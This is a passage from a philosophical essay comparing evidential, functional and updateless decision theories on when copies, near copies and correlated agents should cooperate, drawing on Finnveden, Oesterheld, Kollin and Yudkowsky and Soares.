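Finnveden points out that three things affecting Alice's d change when she looks at some evidence, so her new d is not just her old d updated on that evidence. In his example, Alice is deciding whether to check if Wikipedia describes Bob as a former lumberjack. After she checks, her beliefs take account of what the page says and of the fact that she chose to look. The act whose evidential value she is measuring also changes, from the choice she made before looking to the choice she makes afterwards.

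The coloured lights show how far these can come apart. Suppose the two copies can also make a decision before the lights come on, such as whether to lock themselves into paying. With the original weights on the four policies, the values of d are:

| Decision | Copy's colour unknown | Copy known to see the other colour |
|---|---|---|
| made before the lights come on | 1 | 1 |
| made after seeing red | 0.8 | 0.6 |

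In the top row, the copies have identical inputs when they decide, so knowing that their lights will differ does not change d. In the bottom row, each copy decides after seeing the colour of its own light. An ordinary EDT agent can use only the value of d for its actual position, which is 1 before the lights come on and 0.6 once it has seen red and knows that its copy has seen blue.

Finnveden's preservation result applies only to movement along a row, where the information changes but the act stays the same. The fall from 1 to 0.8 is movement down a column, so it isn't a counterexample, even though the agent could have predicted it.

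Oesterheld's solution to the postal worker problem uses this difference. Before going to the post office, a player can decide to cooperate whatever the worker says. The other players can make the same decision without having heard any predictions, so one player's decision is still evidence about theirs. If everyone decides this way, a prediction of defections can no longer bring them about. Oesterheld also says that a player who had reasoned correctly from the start would cooperate after hearing the prediction, even without having committed to it beforehand. Such an agent is updateless, meaning that it picks the policy that looked best before it heard the prediction.

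Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, rejects this last step. He agrees that an agent may have good reason to bind itself in advance. But if it hasn't done so, its incentives change once it has the information, and he sees no independent reason for it to act on the earlier ones. This seems to be the main disagreement about a player already at the post office, since both sides accept that d for sending the postcard is now close to zero.

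### How quickly similarity runs out

Copies in the same room and copies who see different lights are still very much alike. It is much less certain how far the evidence extends to agents with different histories. Most of the debate about this concerns evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal that agents in distant parts of a very large universe should take one another's values into account because their decisions are correlated.

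The decisions needn't be strongly correlated for this to work. Oesterheld grants that 99.99% of agents may not correlate with us at all. If a billion others do, and our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators. A d of 0.01 is too small to justify cooperating in a donation game with one partner, but it is large enough when one act of cooperation can benefit a great many agents.

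A more serious worry is that d might be practically zero for everyone except close copies. In the donation game, even exact copies can gain from cooperating, because each wants the money for itself. The agents in Oesterheld's proposal care about how the universe goes, and close copies mostly want the same outcome. An agent whose decisions were correlated only with those of its close copies would have nobody to compromise with.

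Oesterheld is sceptical of this objection. Decision theories as currently conceived leave a lot open, so two agents can both follow EDT while wanting entirely different things and arriving at their conditional probabilities by different methods. He admits that firm conclusions are difficult to draw without an agreed formal theory. His argument shows that agents with different values can share a decision theory, but it gives little indication of how strongly their choices would then be correlated.

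In his June 2023 essay *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim argues that two agents need much more than a shared decision theory to be correlated. They must also process information in sufficiently similar ways and have received compatible evidence. He thinks people underestimate how demanding this is. For example, the same fact might lead Alice to different beliefs depending on her mood, or on the voice and status of the person who tells her. He concludes that even a near-perfect copy of him in a slightly different environment might well not be correlated with him.

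To show where correlations are likely to come from, Jim compares two opponents Alice might face after lunch. One is Alice before lunch, and the other is a stranger from elsewhere in the universe who accepts the same decision theory but has no common origin with her. Almost anyone would expect Alice's choice to correlate more strongly with her earlier self's. Biologists likewise usually explain a close resemblance between two animals by common descent, since unrelated species seldom evolve to be so alike. A shared origin also shapes what agents value, so if Alice learns that someone's decisions are correlated with hers, she should expect that agent's values to be closer to her own than a random cooperator's would be.

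DiGiovanni (2025) reaches a similar view in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He takes this as a reason for humans and early AI systems not to change their plans because of ECL, and thinks the same probably applies to advanced superintelligences. Jim cites a 2024 version of the argument and says it makes the same case better than he did. DiGiovanni has since written that the argument "basically holds up".

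Jim's claim about fragility seems too strong, because d comes in degrees. For simplicity, he treats two decisions as either correlated or not, so any small difference that *could* change the answer seems to remove the correlation entirely. But if Alice's mood before lunch has a 30% chance of reversing her answer, d is still 0.4, which is enough for the donation game. A small difference would remove the evidence completely only if it were as likely to reverse her answer as to leave it unchanged. The lunch comparison shows that Alice should expect a higher d with her earlier self than with a stranger, but it doesn't show that her d with the stranger is zero. Jim says that he probably asserted his views more strongly than he held them, and that he came to disagree with some of the essay.

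The claim about values is harder to dismiss because it requires only a ranking of agents by d. If d is much higher for agents who share Alice's values, then most of what she learns from being generous is about agents who would have promoted those values anyway. This casts doubt on extending the argument for cooperation from copies to strangers with other aims. It doesn't affect the argument for copies in the donation game, who have the same character and differ only in whose money they want.

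One reply is that the correlation depends on how abstract the decision is. Finnveden writes in *Asymmetric ECL* that an agent's choice to follow a general policy for dividing the gains from cooperation is plausibly quite analogous to other agents' choices to follow it, because the argument for the policy does not refer to the agent's particular situation. At that level of abstraction, two very different agents may face the same question, much like the players whose letters were in different fonts.

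An agent that has adopted a general policy still has to carry it out through particular acts, each with its own downsides and circumstances. If the agent is free to reconsider when it acts, its choice is evidence mainly about agents in similar circumstances, and there may be few of those. Adopting the policy remains correlated with the choices of a wider group of agents only if it determines what the agent does later.

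## The functional claim that dependence persists wherever the same function is computed

An EDT agent stops paying its copy when d falls too low, which can happen when the agent learns something about itself or the copy. An FDT agent, which doesn't use d, asks what would happen if its decision function had a different output wherever that function is computed.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, even if the machines have different designs and no signal passes between them. In FDT's terms, both machines' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on the function they compute.

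Two working calculators would give the same answers even if they were built on different sides of the universe by species that had discovered arithmetic independently, so shared history is not needed to explain why calculators on Earth agree. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of this broader dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, her notes depend on its output both causally and in the broader sense. A coincidental match does not show dependence of either kind. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

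The rule itself looks much like CDT's:

```
FDT(P, G, x)  =  the act a that maximises  E( V | do( F(P, G, x) = a ) )
```

The variable F(P, G, x) in an agent's model stands for the output of its decision procedure when given exactly the inputs P, G and x. P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, including mathematical as well as physical facts, and x is everything the agent has observed. The model can include this variable before the agent knows its value. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* advises, "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." An agent following this advice intervenes on F(P, G, x), whereas a CDT agent intervenes on its physical act.

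In the donation game against an exact copy with identical inputs, one variable determines both players' acts. The agent pays, because setting the variable to "pay" makes both players pay, which is worth $2 to the agent, while setting it to "keep" makes both keep their dollar, which is worth nothing.

### Why self-knowledge doesn't cut the link

Suppose the agent can follow this argument, and so is almost certain that both it and its copy will pay. One objection is that it should then keep its dollar and collect the $3. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the same objection in Newcomb's problem. They reply that the agent can't imagine acting differently without also imagining a different output from the function. For the agent to keep its dollar, the function would have to output "keep", and then the copy would keep its dollar too. Holding the copy's payment fixed would be like imagining that a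 working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336.

FDT differs most from EDT for the players who know that their policy is to pay but depart from it independently 1% of the time. An EDT agent there keeps its dollar. An FDT agent can know just as much about itself, but it compares what would happen under each possible shared policy. Both players do far better if the policy is to pay, so it pays.

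Predicting its own act can even lead an EDT agent into an obvious mistake. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If an EDT agent is almost sure that it will take the $1, it reasons that if it took the $100, a cosmic ray would probably be the reason. It therefore takes the $1, which confirms its prediction. An FDT agent with the same prediction sees that a different output from its function wouldn't cause a cosmic ray, and takes the $100.

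Knowing its own motives also matters little to an FDT agent. In the smoking lesion, it smokes even if it can't tell what it wants, because the lesion doesn't depend on the output of the agent's decision function.

The same test gives the missing reason for treating a copy differently from Fallenstein's researcher, who e-mails an agent to ask for $100 million after predicting whether it will pay. The agent's function affects whether the researcher writes, but not whether there is a scandal. Outputting "pay" would therefore only cost the agent money, so the FDT agent refuses the researcher but still pays its copy. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version with termites, and stress that the tickle defence does not help an EDT agent there, since the agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge.

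The link holds even when the agent sees the outcome. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its act is no longer evidence about what the second box contains. An FDT agent doesn't condition on what it sees. It uses the observation only to identify which output it is choosing, which is the one its function gives for the input "full". If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the output "leave the $1,000" is worth about $990,000 and "take it" at most about $11,000, so the agent leaves it. Schwarz remarks that the agent can see the million, but that this is irrelevant under FDT.

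This robustness requires a strange kind of supposition. A function can't give a different output for the same input, so an agent that will in fact pay is supposing something mathematically impossible when it considers not paying. Schwarz points out that FDT has no account of how to compute probabilities under such a supposition, and he doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares had to frame it as a mathematical falsehood. They admit that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

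In practice, the conclusion depends on the graph G, which someone has to supply to show what else changes when the function's output changes. Nobody has a general method for drawing this graph. There is only one sensible way to draw it for exact copies with identical inputs, but the right way is unclear when the copies differ.

### The same function with different inputs

If one copy sees a red light and the other a blue one, the agent that sees red intervenes on F(P, G, red), while its copy's act comes from F(P, G, blue). These are separate variables, so unless the graph connects them, changing one does not change the other, and paying loses the agent a dollar, as it does under CDT.

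*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* reads the formula this way, so that an FDT agent considers interventions only on what FDT recommends to agents with its precise probabilities, graph and observations, not to copies that have observed something else. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the transparent boxes the same way. When their agent considers its output for a full box, the probability of its output for an empty box does not change.

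Read strictly, the formula makes FDT far more sensitive to small differences than EDT is. Its x contains everything the agent has observed, so a different font on the instructions or a draught in one of the rooms would be enough to separate the two variables. For an EDT agent, a different font barely lowers d.

Defenders of FDT can reply that the part of an agent that makes a decision is much smaller than the whole agent. Someone standing in a field feels the wind on their face, but before deciding anything they can reduce the donation game to its payoffs and the fact that the other player reasons the same way. The wind is then not an input to the function that makes the decision, and that function may also be running in many places where nobody feels any wind.

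In a stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but anyone hunting alone does better to choose a hare. Two strangers might both recognise the game, do the same short calculation and go for the stag. On this view, one calculation determines both choices, though neither hunter controls the other. If each stranger instead had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, they would almost certainly fail to match, because a drawing draws on memories and tastes that the two don't share.

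The reply works only if the agent discards the detail. The choice of someone still wavering between decision theories probably depends heavily on their personality and on the last argument they heard, and few others will compute the same function. So an agent will often be unsure whether one variable governs both players. Let c be the probability that one does, and suppose that otherwise nothing the agent imagines changing would affect the copy. Then paying gains 3c - 1 dollars, and the agent should pay if c is above one third. This is EDT's condition with c in place of d, but the two numbers can be very different.

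### Choosing for both copies at once

Discarding detail doesn't help when the copies should do different things. Suppose an agent learns that it is number 1 of two new copies, numbered 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

Write S for the program they share. Copy 1 wants to know what S(1) = A would imply about S(2), and by symmetry there are two possible answers:

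- It implies S(2) = A. Then S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, and copy 1 expects nothing whichever letter it chooses.
- It implies S(2) = B. Then S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, and copy 1 expects $10 whichever letter it chooses. It may as well choose A. But copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

The copies fail even though they may assume whichever link between their outputs they like. They succeed if the program puts the number aside, compares complete policies, and looks at the number only afterwards:

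| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $10 |
| 4 | B | A | $10 |

Policies 3 and 4 tie, so the program needs a fixed way to break ties, such as taking the one listed first. Both copies then select policy 3, and each does what that policy prescribes for its own number. This requires both copies to have the same code and preferences.

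The copies could also get their money without choosing a policy, if each started out convinced that copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, whatever the other does. But that builds the answer into their beliefs, and such beliefs can also lead to a worse outcome. Suppose two copies each get $100 if both press a left button, $200 if both press a right button, and nothing otherwise. If each is convinced that the other presses left, both press left and get $100. If they compared policies instead, both would press right and get $200.

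Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT, can select policies in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that does so, although their published formula selects acts. With red and blue lights, selecting policies leads both copies to pay, because paying on both colours gives each player $2, while paying on only one colour gives an average of $1 across the two positions and never paying gives nothing.

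Choosing a policy can also restore cooperation between players with unequal roles. Two EDT agents kept their money when paying cost $1 on red and $2.50 on blue. If both pay, the player on red gains $2 and the player on blue gains 50 cents, an average of $1.25, which is more than any other policy yields. But if paying costs $3.50 on blue, the best policy is to pay only on red. This averages $1, compared with 75 cents if both pay, although the player on red pays $1 and gets nothing back.

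A player that knows it is on red may well ask why it should care how it would have done on blue. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Sylvester Kollin compares this kind of choice to the thought experiments of John Rawls and John Harsanyi, in which people judge an arrangement without knowing their own place in it. This standpoint makes an unequal game equal, because whoever chooses the policy chooses it for both positions.

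*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues against the published formula by distinguishing acts from policies. An agent that could bind itself in advance would choose one policy for itself and for any copies that might observe something else, so it could bind itself to an act that the formula wouldn't recommend when the time came. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents simply act as they would ideally have precommitted to act. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) examine the wider question of when agents would keep their own properties over time, and sketch results for several versions of UDT.

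### A copy that is only close

Policies deal with one function that receives different inputs. They don't help if the players compute different functions, and Kollin thinks this is the normal case outside thought experiments. No real agent can carry out an ideal decision theory exactly. It estimates expected utilities from samples, relies on rules of thumb and cuts corners, and two agents will probably cut different corners. Each procedure then has its own variable:

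```
                ideal theory
                /          \
               v            v
         agent's           copy's
      approximation     approximation
               |            |
               v            v
         agent's act     copy's act
```

Kollin assumes that the two approximations are independent given the ideal theory's recommendation. For example, suppose the agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend paying or keeping, and that each player independently matches its recommendation 90% of the time.

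An EDT agent reasons up the left side of the diagram and down the right. As with the players who shared an unknown inclination, the copy pays with probability 0.82 if the agent pays and 0.18 if it doesn't. So d is 0.64, and the EDT agent pays.

An FDT agent intervenes on its own approximation of the ideal theory. This cuts the arrow into that variable, so the output the agent imagines tells it nothing about the ideal theory, and it assigns probability 0.5 to its copy paying in either case. Paying then has an expected value of $0.50 and keeping the dollar has an expected value of $1.50, so both the agent and its copy keep their dollars.

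FDT's verdict doesn't depend on how often the players agree. Suppose instead that the copy has a 64% chance of computing exactly the same function as the agent, and otherwise chooses at random. The copy again pays with probability 0.82 if the agent pays and 0.18 if it doesn't, so an EDT agent has the same d as before. But an FDT agent now has a 64% chance of moving the copy's choice along with its own, so c is 0.64, rather than zero as in Kollin's example, and the agent pays.

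Kollin accepts that the agent could in principle appeal to the chance that both players happen to use the same approximation. But he thinks this chance is far too small, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, and the slightest difference produces a different function. He compares the problem to an odd version of CDT on which a perfect physical duplicate of an agent is the agent. On that view, two duplicates would pay each other, but they would stop if someone repainted one of their rooms, because they would no longer be perfect duplicates.

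He also considers the possibility that both players follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases, such as a standard prisoner's dilemma, and only approximate it in hard ones. He answers that they would have to draw the line between easy and hard cases in exactly the same place. This is because each of his variables stands for a whole table of recommendations, and two tables that differ in even one entry are different tables.

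This seems stricter than it needs to be. The two calculators have different designs and might well disagree about some enormous sum, but both can add 6288 and 1048. If two near copies both solve the donation game without error, it is reasonable to represent that part of their reasoning with one variable, whatever they do elsewhere. Kollin's other answer is better: real decisions are messy, and agents will hardly ever have a probability close to one of doing exactly what the ideal theory recommends. His argument is therefore strongest when both players are likely to make mistakes.

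### Whether the link can survive approximation

Levinstein and Soares describe FDT's reasoning about a twin in almost the same words as for exact copies, except that the other player runs "(a close approximation of) my algorithm". Kollin objects that they never explain why a close approximation would be enough. Levinstein and Soares do say they want the outputs of an agent and of a decent but imperfect approximation of it to still vary together in the agent's hypotheticals. They also admit that FDT needs a full theory of when two algorithms are similar in the relevant way, and that nobody has one.

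Their other examples include one case where a prediction depends on the person's decision procedure and one where it doesn't. Death might find out where someone will be tomorrow by checking an appointment book, without knowing anything about how the person thinks. If the book is reliable, its entries still depend on the person's decision procedure. But suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. Then the prediction doesn't depend on the player's procedure, however accurate it is, so a blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes.

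A near copy fits neither pattern. It resembles the agent in how it reasons, not just in eye colour, but nobody built it by consulting the agent, as the writer of the appointment book in effect did. Kollin allows that FDT can cope with an imperfect predictor that is trying to approximate *this particular agent*, since the prediction then depends on the agent's own procedure. If the copy's procedure were an approximation of the agent's, the agent could likewise affect the copy, though the copy might not be able to affect the agent. His objection concerns players who resemble each other because both derive from a common source.

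Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model or a random element weakens the dependence between two systems without removing it. In their example, a cosmic ray strikes a calculator's circuits. Both machines are computing the same sum and the error comes afterwards, so changing the sum would still change both displays most of the time. In Kollin's account, the errors come before the variable on which the agent intervenes. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an agent's mistakes are accidents that happen to a shared calculation or part of what makes the agent's calculation its own.

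An agent that takes its mistakes to be accidents could intervene on the ideal theory directly. In the example, setting the ideal recommendation to "pay" makes each player pay with probability 0.9, and setting it to "keep" makes each pay with probability 0.1. "Pay" then comes out $1.60 better. Kollin discusses a version of this idea, in which each agent imagines that it is the ideal player, and argues that it unravels:

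1. The agent imagines that it is an ideal player facing an approximator.
2. The approximator is also imagining that it is an ideal player. It takes itself to be in a game between two ideal players, so it pays.
3. An ideal player that knows this should keep its dollar, since the approximator will pay anyway.
4. The copy reasons in the same way, so both keep their dollar.

The third step is questionable because it takes the approximator's payment as settled. The approximator pays only because it is trying to follow the ideal theory, and the agent is imagining that the theory recommends something different. If both players ask what the theory recommends to one approximator facing another, they are asking the same question, so the answer "keep" would apply to both. Kollin grants that a proper formal account might show whether such an agent has any real influence on its copy. If it has none, he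 says, the agents are only pretending, and it is hard to see why they wouldn't defect.

A comment on Kollin's post rejects the argument's framing. The commenter writes that people add logical variables to a model to get a practical picture of what happens when they make decisions. Agents who care about different things may draw the variables differently, and the history of an agent's software doesn't determine one correct diagram. On this view, an agent facing a near copy may use a common variable for itself and the copy if that makes the model better.

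That would allow FDT agents to cooperate with near copies, but FDT would then give little guidance on when they should. An agent that drew a common variable wherever it found a strong correlation would abstain from smoking because of the lesion. Some bad choices of common variable also look attractive in a single game. Identical twins share their genes, so one could invent a "genetic decision theory" under which an agent chooses on behalf of everyone with its genome. Twins who both followed it would pay each other, but a twin who followed it would also pay a brother who follows CDT and keeps his dollar. To avoid both errors, the modeller needs to know how much dependence a given degree of similarity in *reasoning* creates, and nobody has worked that out.

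### Updateless choice with conditional probabilities

Kollin's own suggestion is to give up the intervention and keep the rest. He uses a classification by Scott Garrabrant, who sorts decision theories by three yes-or-no questions. Does the agent evaluate its options by counterfactual suppositions, or by conditional probabilities? Does it choose from the standpoint it had before its observations? Does it think of itself as an algorithm, or as a particular physical thing? FDT combines counterfactuals, the earlier standpoint and algorithms, which makes it a form of updateless CDT. Replacing only the counterfactuals gives updateless EDT:

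```
Updateless CDT:  choose the policy π that maximises
    sum over outcomes o of  U(o) × P(o, if my program were to output π)

Updateless EDT:  choose the policy π that maximises
    sum over outcomes o of  U(o) × P(o | my program outputs π)
```

Two updateless EDT agents can cooperate in the example with approximations because they use the probabilities 0.82 and 0.18. Neither has to decide whether the two procedures count as one function. They can also handle differing observations by choosing a policy.

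An updateless EDT agent also refuses the researcher's request for $100 million. It chooses as if no e-mail had arrived yet, and at that point its willingness to pay is no evidence about a scandal. An agent can therefore pay its copy and refuse the researcher without intervening on a function. The refusal depends on updatelessness, which ordinary EDT lacks.

Wei Dai seems to have had something like this in mind from the start. According to a discussion that Kollin quotes, Dai doesn't endorse FDT's use of causal graphs for mathematical facts, and hopes for an approach that conditions on claims the agent is logically uncertain about. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT, but they had no definition of conditional probability that works for false claims about a function's output. An agent that hasn't yet worked out its output can suppose either answer, but once it has a proof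 of the answer, it faces much the same difficulty as an FDT agent.

The usual argument for the counterfactual version is Troll Bridge, in which an evidential agent may refuse to cross a safe bridge. Kollin finds it unclear what to conclude from that problem. He also doesn't claim that updateless EDT guarantees cooperation. Agents with little computing power may overlook the correlation, or may reason like CDT agents because tracking causal effects takes less computation than tracking every correlation. Agents whose developers gave them slightly different starting principles may also have drifted so far apart by the time they meet that d is low. He concludes that someone who wants an updateless agent to cooperate with similar opponents should, other things being equal, prefer the evidential version. He thinks neither version is better by any neutral measure.

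Self-knowledge becomes a threat again under this version because the agent relies on evidence. Suppose the agent in the example works out that the ideal theory recommends paying. Its copy will now pay with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does, so d is zero and the agent should keep its dollar. Disregarding its observations won't help, since it learned the recommendation by calculation. Kollin has updateless EDT agents choose from an "earlier logical vantage point", which would restore a d of 0.64 if the agent chose as though it hadn't yet done that calculation. But it is unclear how far back such an agent should go, because an agent that set aside all its mathematics couldn't compare policies.

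## Whether an agent should learn what would change the correlation

The players at the post office all did worse because each heard a reliable report of what the others would do. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power", adapting Paul Almond's remark that lack of knowledge is power. An agent that can foresee the loss has a reason to avoid the report, or to make sure that hearing it won't matter.

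The harmful fact can also be the result of a coin toss rather than something about another player. In counterfactual mugging, an extremely reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before learning how the coin landed, the agent should want to be one that pays on tails, since this is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. Once it has seen tails, paying costs it $100 and gains it nothing.

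Oesterheld's solution, as with the players at the post office, is to commit oneself beforehand. He thinks an agent should do this even after the coin has landed, as long as it doesn't know the result. It could also replace many particular commitments with a general one to be updateless. Such an agent still responds to what it observes. It throws away an apple that tastes foul, because it would have decided in advance to do so. The essay *Can you control the past?* similarly, though tentatively, suggests that attractive versions of EDT have to follow the policy one would have wanted to commit to from a position that "forgets" some of what one now knows.

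It is less obvious that an EDT agent choosing its own future decision rule would choose this one.

### What an EDT agent wants from its successor

Finnveden treats self-modification as the choice of a successor, and calls the successor that an EDT agent would choose "son-of-EDT". In his example, Alice and Bob each deploy an agent to play a game in which paying $1 sends the other side $10. Each can deploy either a program that always defects or an updateless EDT agent with its maker's prior and values. Alice is almost certain that two updateless agents would act alike. She thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either kind, and that her choice of successor is no evidence about his choice or about what any successor will do.

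An updateless successor would pay. By Alice's prior, paying is worth -$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4, and not paying is worth about nothing, since Bob's updateless agent would then probably not pay either. But Alice's choice of which agent to deploy gives her no evidence about the money coming from Bob's side, so she expects $5 from there either way. She therefore expects to end up with $4 if she deploys the updateless agent and $5 if she deploys the defector, so she deploys the defector.

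The close match between the two updateless agents gives Alice no reason to deploy one. She would have a reason if her choice of successor were evidence about Bob's, and with these payoffs a d of more than 0.1 between the two choices would be enough. Finnveden suspects that, in general, an EDT agent wants its successor to benefit whoever the *parent* was correlated with when it chose the successor, rather than whoever the successor is correlated with later.

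Updateless EDT uses the parent's prior to assess the evidential value of the successor's act. Son-of-EDT is what the parent builds after assessing the evidential value of its own choice of successor. The two often agree. If two copies design their successors before the red and blue lights come on, each has a d of 1 at that moment and builds a successor that pays on either colour, as an updateless agent would. The two theories give different advice when the successors are much more alike, or much less alike, than the parents were.

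A similar result holds for CDT. Oesterheld illustrates it with an agent that will be copied atom by atom overnight and must play a donation game against the copies the next day. Before the copying, the agent can cause all of them to cooperate by committing to cooperate itself, so under CDT it should. But the commitment gives it no reason to cooperate with copies made before it committed. An agent that modifies itself under either theory preserves the connections that mattered under that theory at the time, which are causal for a CDT agent and evidential for an EDT agent.

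Finnveden's argument applies only to players that can't observe or predict each other. He thinks the updateless agent would be a much better choice than the defector if Alice and Bob could each see which successor the other had deployed.

### Three players who can buy information

A successor that acts on its parent's correlations may not know exactly what they were, and could look for evidence about them. To find out which evidence is worth having, Finnveden returns to the circle of Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's, each with a d of 0.5, and Alice does best to pay $1 to send Carol $3. As shorthand, he says that Alice can "influence" Bob, although nothing she does has any effect on him.

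He now adds three buttons that cost $0.10 each. Button a shows whether Alice's influence over Bob is total (d = 1) or nil (d = 0). Button b shows the same for Bob's influence over Carol, and button c for Carol's over Alice. The three answers are independent, and everyone thinks each is equally likely to be "total" or "nil". Before pressing anything, each player commits to a policy for which buttons to press and what to pay after each result.

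Alice has three policies to compare:

| Alice's policy | Corresponding policy for Bob | Cost to Alice | Expected receipts due to her choice | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always pay Carol | always pay Alice | $1.00 | 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 | $0.50 |
| press a, pay Carol if Alice can influence Bob | press b, pay Alice if Bob can influence Carol | $0.10 + $0.50 | 0.5 × 0.5 × $3 = $0.75 | $0.15 |
| press c, pay Carol if Carol can influence Alice | press a, pay Alice if Alice can influence Bob | $0.10 + $0.50 | 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 | $0.90 |

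In the second policy, Alice checks whether she has any influence before spending money to use it, which halves what she expects to pay. But if Bob follows the corresponding policy, he checks his influence over Carol, which has nothing to do with Alice. Half the time he finds that he has none and sends Alice nothing, even when she has total influence over him. Alice saves 50 cents in payments but loses 75 cents in receipts, and she also pays for the button.

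In the third policy, Alice checks whether Carol can influence *her*. Bob then checks whether Alice can influence him, and pays her only if she can. If she can't, her choice wouldn't have changed what he did anyway. Alice is $0.60 worse off on average when she has no influence and $2.40 better off when she has total influence, for an average gain of $0.90.

Button c would still be worth pressing at any price below 50 cents, but pressing button a in order to follow the second policy would be a mistake even if it were free. Finnveden concludes that an agent should investigate who can influence it, and should investigate its own influence only where that is relevant to something else. He calls this conclusion "quite wild" and is unsure whether it means that people should settle on their first impression of whom they can influence and never think about it again. He doubts that this is quite right,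 but thinks it is closer to the truth than he had expected.

He finds the result less strange when he compares it to a market. Having influence over someone is like valuing what they have to sell. It helps if goods go to the people who value them most, so it is useful for Alice to know how much others value hers. But learning how much she values Bob's goods mostly shifts bargaining power, and she can leave it to Bob to find out whether he should supply her.

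The buttons could stand for ordinary facts, such as whether Bob's algorithm resembles Alice's, or for the answer to a philosophical question. In the second case, Alice might already have all the information she will ever get about both algorithms but be unsure what conditional probabilities to draw from it. Button a would then show what she would conclude on reflection. Finnveden warns that this reading involves logical or even philosophical uncertainty, which standard probability theory handles badly.

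Alice must ignore her own decision when judging Carol's influence, because taking it as given always makes that influence come out as zero. If every player made this mistake, each would conclude that nobody could influence them, and all the payments would stop. Finnveden guesses that Alice can safely use any evidence except her own act and its effects, since such evidence leaves the expected value of d unchanged under his "no prediction" assumption.

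The advice about influence also depends on that assumption. In Newcomb's problem, where the correlation comes entirely from prediction, he thinks an agent probably *should* care how good the predictor is, which is a question about the agent's own influence.

### Two players in the same position

The odd advice about influence disappears when two players have the same beliefs and opportunities, because evidence that Alice can influence Bob is then also evidence that Bob can influence Alice. Suppose they play the donation game and believe there is a 70% chance that d is 0.5 and a 30% chance that it is 0.1. Paying is worth 3d − 1 dollars, which is 50 cents if d is 0.5 and −70 cents if it is 0.1. A button that costs 10 cents reveals d.

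```
always pay                      =  0.7 × $0.50 - 0.3 × $0.70   =  $0.14
press, then pay if d is high    =  0.7 × $0.50 - $0.10         =  $0.25
```

The button is worth up to 21 cents to each of them, because it saves them from paying when the correlation is too weak. More generally, let p be the probability that d is high. Pressing is better than always paying if the button costs less than 0.7 × (1 − p) dollars, and better than doing nothing if it costs less than 0.5 × p dollars. Unless the players already know whether d is high, some price is low enough to meet both conditions. So players in symmetrical positions should buy evidence about their correlation if it is cheap enough and could change whether they pay.

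### When an EDT agent would rather not know

Alice's policies in these examples bind her later self. An ordinary EDT agent that can't bind itself will choose again after learning something, based on the correlations it has by then. Finnveden thinks it will therefore mainly want evidence that bears on both its present correlations and its later ones. Its later self won't act on evidence that bears only on the present correlations, and the agent has no wish for its later self to act on evidence that bears only on the later ones.

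An agent may even do better by staying ignorant. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of acquiring power, and only one of them will. Each could gain from an arrangement in which whoever gets power gives some weight to the other's aims. Once Alice learns that she will get power, she may no longer have a reason to honour the arrangement. Unless she can commit to it beforehand, she and Bob may both do better if she doesn't find out too soon.

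Wells's *Evidence and Rationalization* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem called Viewcomb, in which the player may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Suppose the predictor is right 60% of the time. A player who follows EDT and looks will take both boxes whatever is inside, because that is the better act once the contents are known. Looking therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000. Taking one box without looking has an expected value of $600,000, so under EDT the player shouldn't look.

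This conflicts with I. J. Good's theorem, which is supposed to prove that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Critics of EDT often cite the conflict. But Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false, and Wells reports a proof by Patrick Maher that CDT sometimes violates it too. Wells therefore doesn't count Viewcomb against EDT.

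Evidentialists can also defend the refusal to look. According to *Don't look now* (Ahmed and Salow 2017), the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and looking is rational only when it does this. The player in Viewcomb would take both boxes after seeing either a full box or an empty one, so looking wouldn't make the act depend on the contents. The principle also fits the players at the post office, who would defect whether the news was good or bad. Pressing button c does make the act depend on the answer, because Alice pays Carol after one result and not the other.

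### Arranging what one will learn

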